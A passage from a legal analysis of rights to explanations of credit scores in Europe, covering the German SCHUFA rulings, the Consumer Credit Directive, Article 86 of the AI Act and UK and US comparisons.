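German courts initially disagreed about what the two rulings required. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held that a bureau has to explain which inputs affected a score, in what way and with what weight, and can't refuse by citing trade secrecy (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Another Bavarian court accepted that the weights were secrets the bureau could withhold. In July 2025 the higher court in Munich held that a claim to stop automated scoring altogether fails unless the person shows that someone made a decision largely on the basis of the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

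Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the main case, which began with a letter that SCHUFA sent a man in October 2023. The letter listed every score SCHUFA had supplied about him in the previous year and graded types of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". The scores for a single bank put his probability of meeting his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they varied.

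A court in Chemnitz dismissed a man's claim to an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated his score. The appeal court in Dresden partly reversed this and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that had influenced the score most. The Federal Court of Justice set that order aside and sent the case back to Dresden. According to Pfitzer, the Dresden judges had treated it as irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The federal judges held that he was entitled to an explanation only if another company had relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him.

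This created a problem of proof, because a refused applicant can't see how the bank made its decision. The federal judges therefore held that if the applicant shows that SCHUFA sent a company his score and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was the main cause unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves, but that doesn't defeat the presumption, because the duty doesn't show how much weight a bank actually gives the score. Several higher regional courts, including Munich's, had required applicants to prove more.

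Under the presumption, a vendor in Germany that denies responsibility for a refusal may need information from the lender, such as evidence that the applicant failed the lender's own income rule. The lender may have little reason to provide it. This reverses the usual problem with bought models, found in the United States, where the lender needs information from the vendor to explain its refusal.

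If the score was decisive, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was not enough. Pfitzer reports that the bureau must explain the criteria behind its grades, how it weights the types of data, and obvious puzzles such as why the scores varied so widely. The federal judges also rejected a general claim of trade secrecy, but they did not think the GDPR entitles people to know how scientifically sound the scoring model is. A bureau could therefore have to explain accurately how a poor model produced a score, but not have to disclose that the model is poor.

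Austria's highest administrative court ruled similarly in June 2026. The scoring company had complained that it shouldn't be enough if it had "somehow, somewhere, sometime" perhaps contributed to an automated decision. The court confirmed that the right under Article 15(1)(h) requires an Article 22 decision, and that a score counts as one when it plays a decisive role for the company that receives it (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

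### An explanation only after the refusal

SCHUFA presented the October judgment as a victory, and the German commentator Hubrig (2026) partly agrees in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. She welcomes the presumption but objects that people can examine how the bureau weights its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, the judges turned a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards.

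The wording of the GDPR gives her some support. It requires controllers to provide information about the logic involved "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so courts could require it in other cases too. However, anyone can already obtain the data a bureau holds about them and have mistakes corrected before applying for credit. They can't demand the weighting in advance, which mainly hurts people who want to know which debt to pay off first. The American duty to give reasons wouldn't help them either, since it also applies only after an adverse decision.

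SCHUFA had meanwhile started to replace the disputed scores. Its older scores used more than 250 criteria, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). Hubrig reports that since spring 2026 the bureau has gradually been moving to a score with twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. It is due to finish the changeover by the end of 2028, according to ad-hocnews (2026). Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new German provision on scoring, was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

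A score with twelve criteria is much easier to explain because the bureau can show an applicant her result on each one, as with a points scorecard.

### New duties on the lender

Newer European laws require the lender to explain as well. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026 through each country's own legislation. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

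The directive covers more refusals than Article 22 of the GDPR because automated processing need only be involved in the assessment, so a loan officer's review doesn't remove the right to an explanation. In practice the lender needs enough information from the bureau to explain a bought score, which puts it in roughly the position of an American bank. A lender that rejects someone after consulting a credit database must also identify the database and the categories of data it took into account. An applicant who learns the bureau's name this way can send it a GDPR request. The directive does not cover mortgages and generally excludes loans above €100,000.

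Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires the lender to explain. It covers significant decisions that a "deployer", here the lender, bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most of those that score people's creditworthiness. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the lender to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so in credit it will probably matter most in cases those laws miss, such as when a loan officer refuses a mortgage after considering a score.

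The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal for that amendment delayed the first three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so under that wording it was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could still argue that the right has no effect yet, because the delayed sections include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. They also include Article 13, which requires a vendor to give lenders the information they need to interpret a system's output. If that argument failed, the lender could owe applicants an explanation more than a year before its vendor had to provide that information.

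In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, separately from the AI amendment. Its draft of Article 22 would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision. Another change would let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. Bureaus might use this to refuse a request from an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit, although contesting an automated decision is itself a data protection right.

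The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can comment, contest them and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, so a bureau there can still argue that only the lender makes a decision. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone because of a bureau's information has to name the bureau but doesn't have to state the principal reasons.

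### Whether an explanation can comply in form only

Critics of these rights argue that a company can comply with technical output that looks like an explanation but doesn't help anyone contest a refusal. A chart of feature attributions, for example, might satisfy a busy official even if the applicant can't use it. SCHUFA's table of plus and minus signs and Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting show that the worry is realistic, because neither applicant could tell from the company's answer what had gone wrong.

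The best reply to the critics is that the courts rejected both answers. Under the standard they applied, the applicant must be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision, so attribution software alone won't be enough. European law requires more here than Regulation B does. An American notice can just say "length of credit history", but a German bureau would probably also have to say that the history was too short and roughly how much that counted.

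The European rulings do less to ensure accuracy, since neither the Court of Justice nor the German federal judges set a test for whether a clear explanation accurately describes the model. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company can pick whichever reasonable summary suits it, and the rulings don't prescribe a reference applicant or a method for ranking factors. Regulation B's comments at least describe two acceptable comparisons. In Europe the main protection is that an authority or court can look behind the explanation, but this can be slow. CK won in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the ruling in 2025.

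### Asking the vendor directly

European applicants nevertheless have one clear advantage over American ones, which is a claim against the company that produced the score.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller that made the automated decision, which can be the vendor | On request, if the score largely determined the outcome |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | On request, if the assessment involved automated processing |
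| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender, as deployer | On request, after a significant decision based on a high-risk system |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender, or a vendor that is itself a creditor | After adverse action |

Suppose the woman in the car loan case lived in Germany and the vendor was a bureau like SCHUFA. The bank refused her soon after receiving her score of 85, so the courts would presume that the score was decisive. She could ask the vendor how it had weighted her payment history against her utilisation. If it refused on grounds of secrecy, she could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information. In the United States, she would first have to show that the vendor was a creditor, or sue and seek the same information as evidence.

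Her German claim would also help the bank. A bank that can't persuade a vendor to explain its reason codes could tell refused applicants that they have a right to ask the vendor. A vendor that has to answer hundreds of these requests may prefer to give the bank proper explanations. The vendor could still explain only its own score, so she would have to ask the bank about any rules the bank applied itself.
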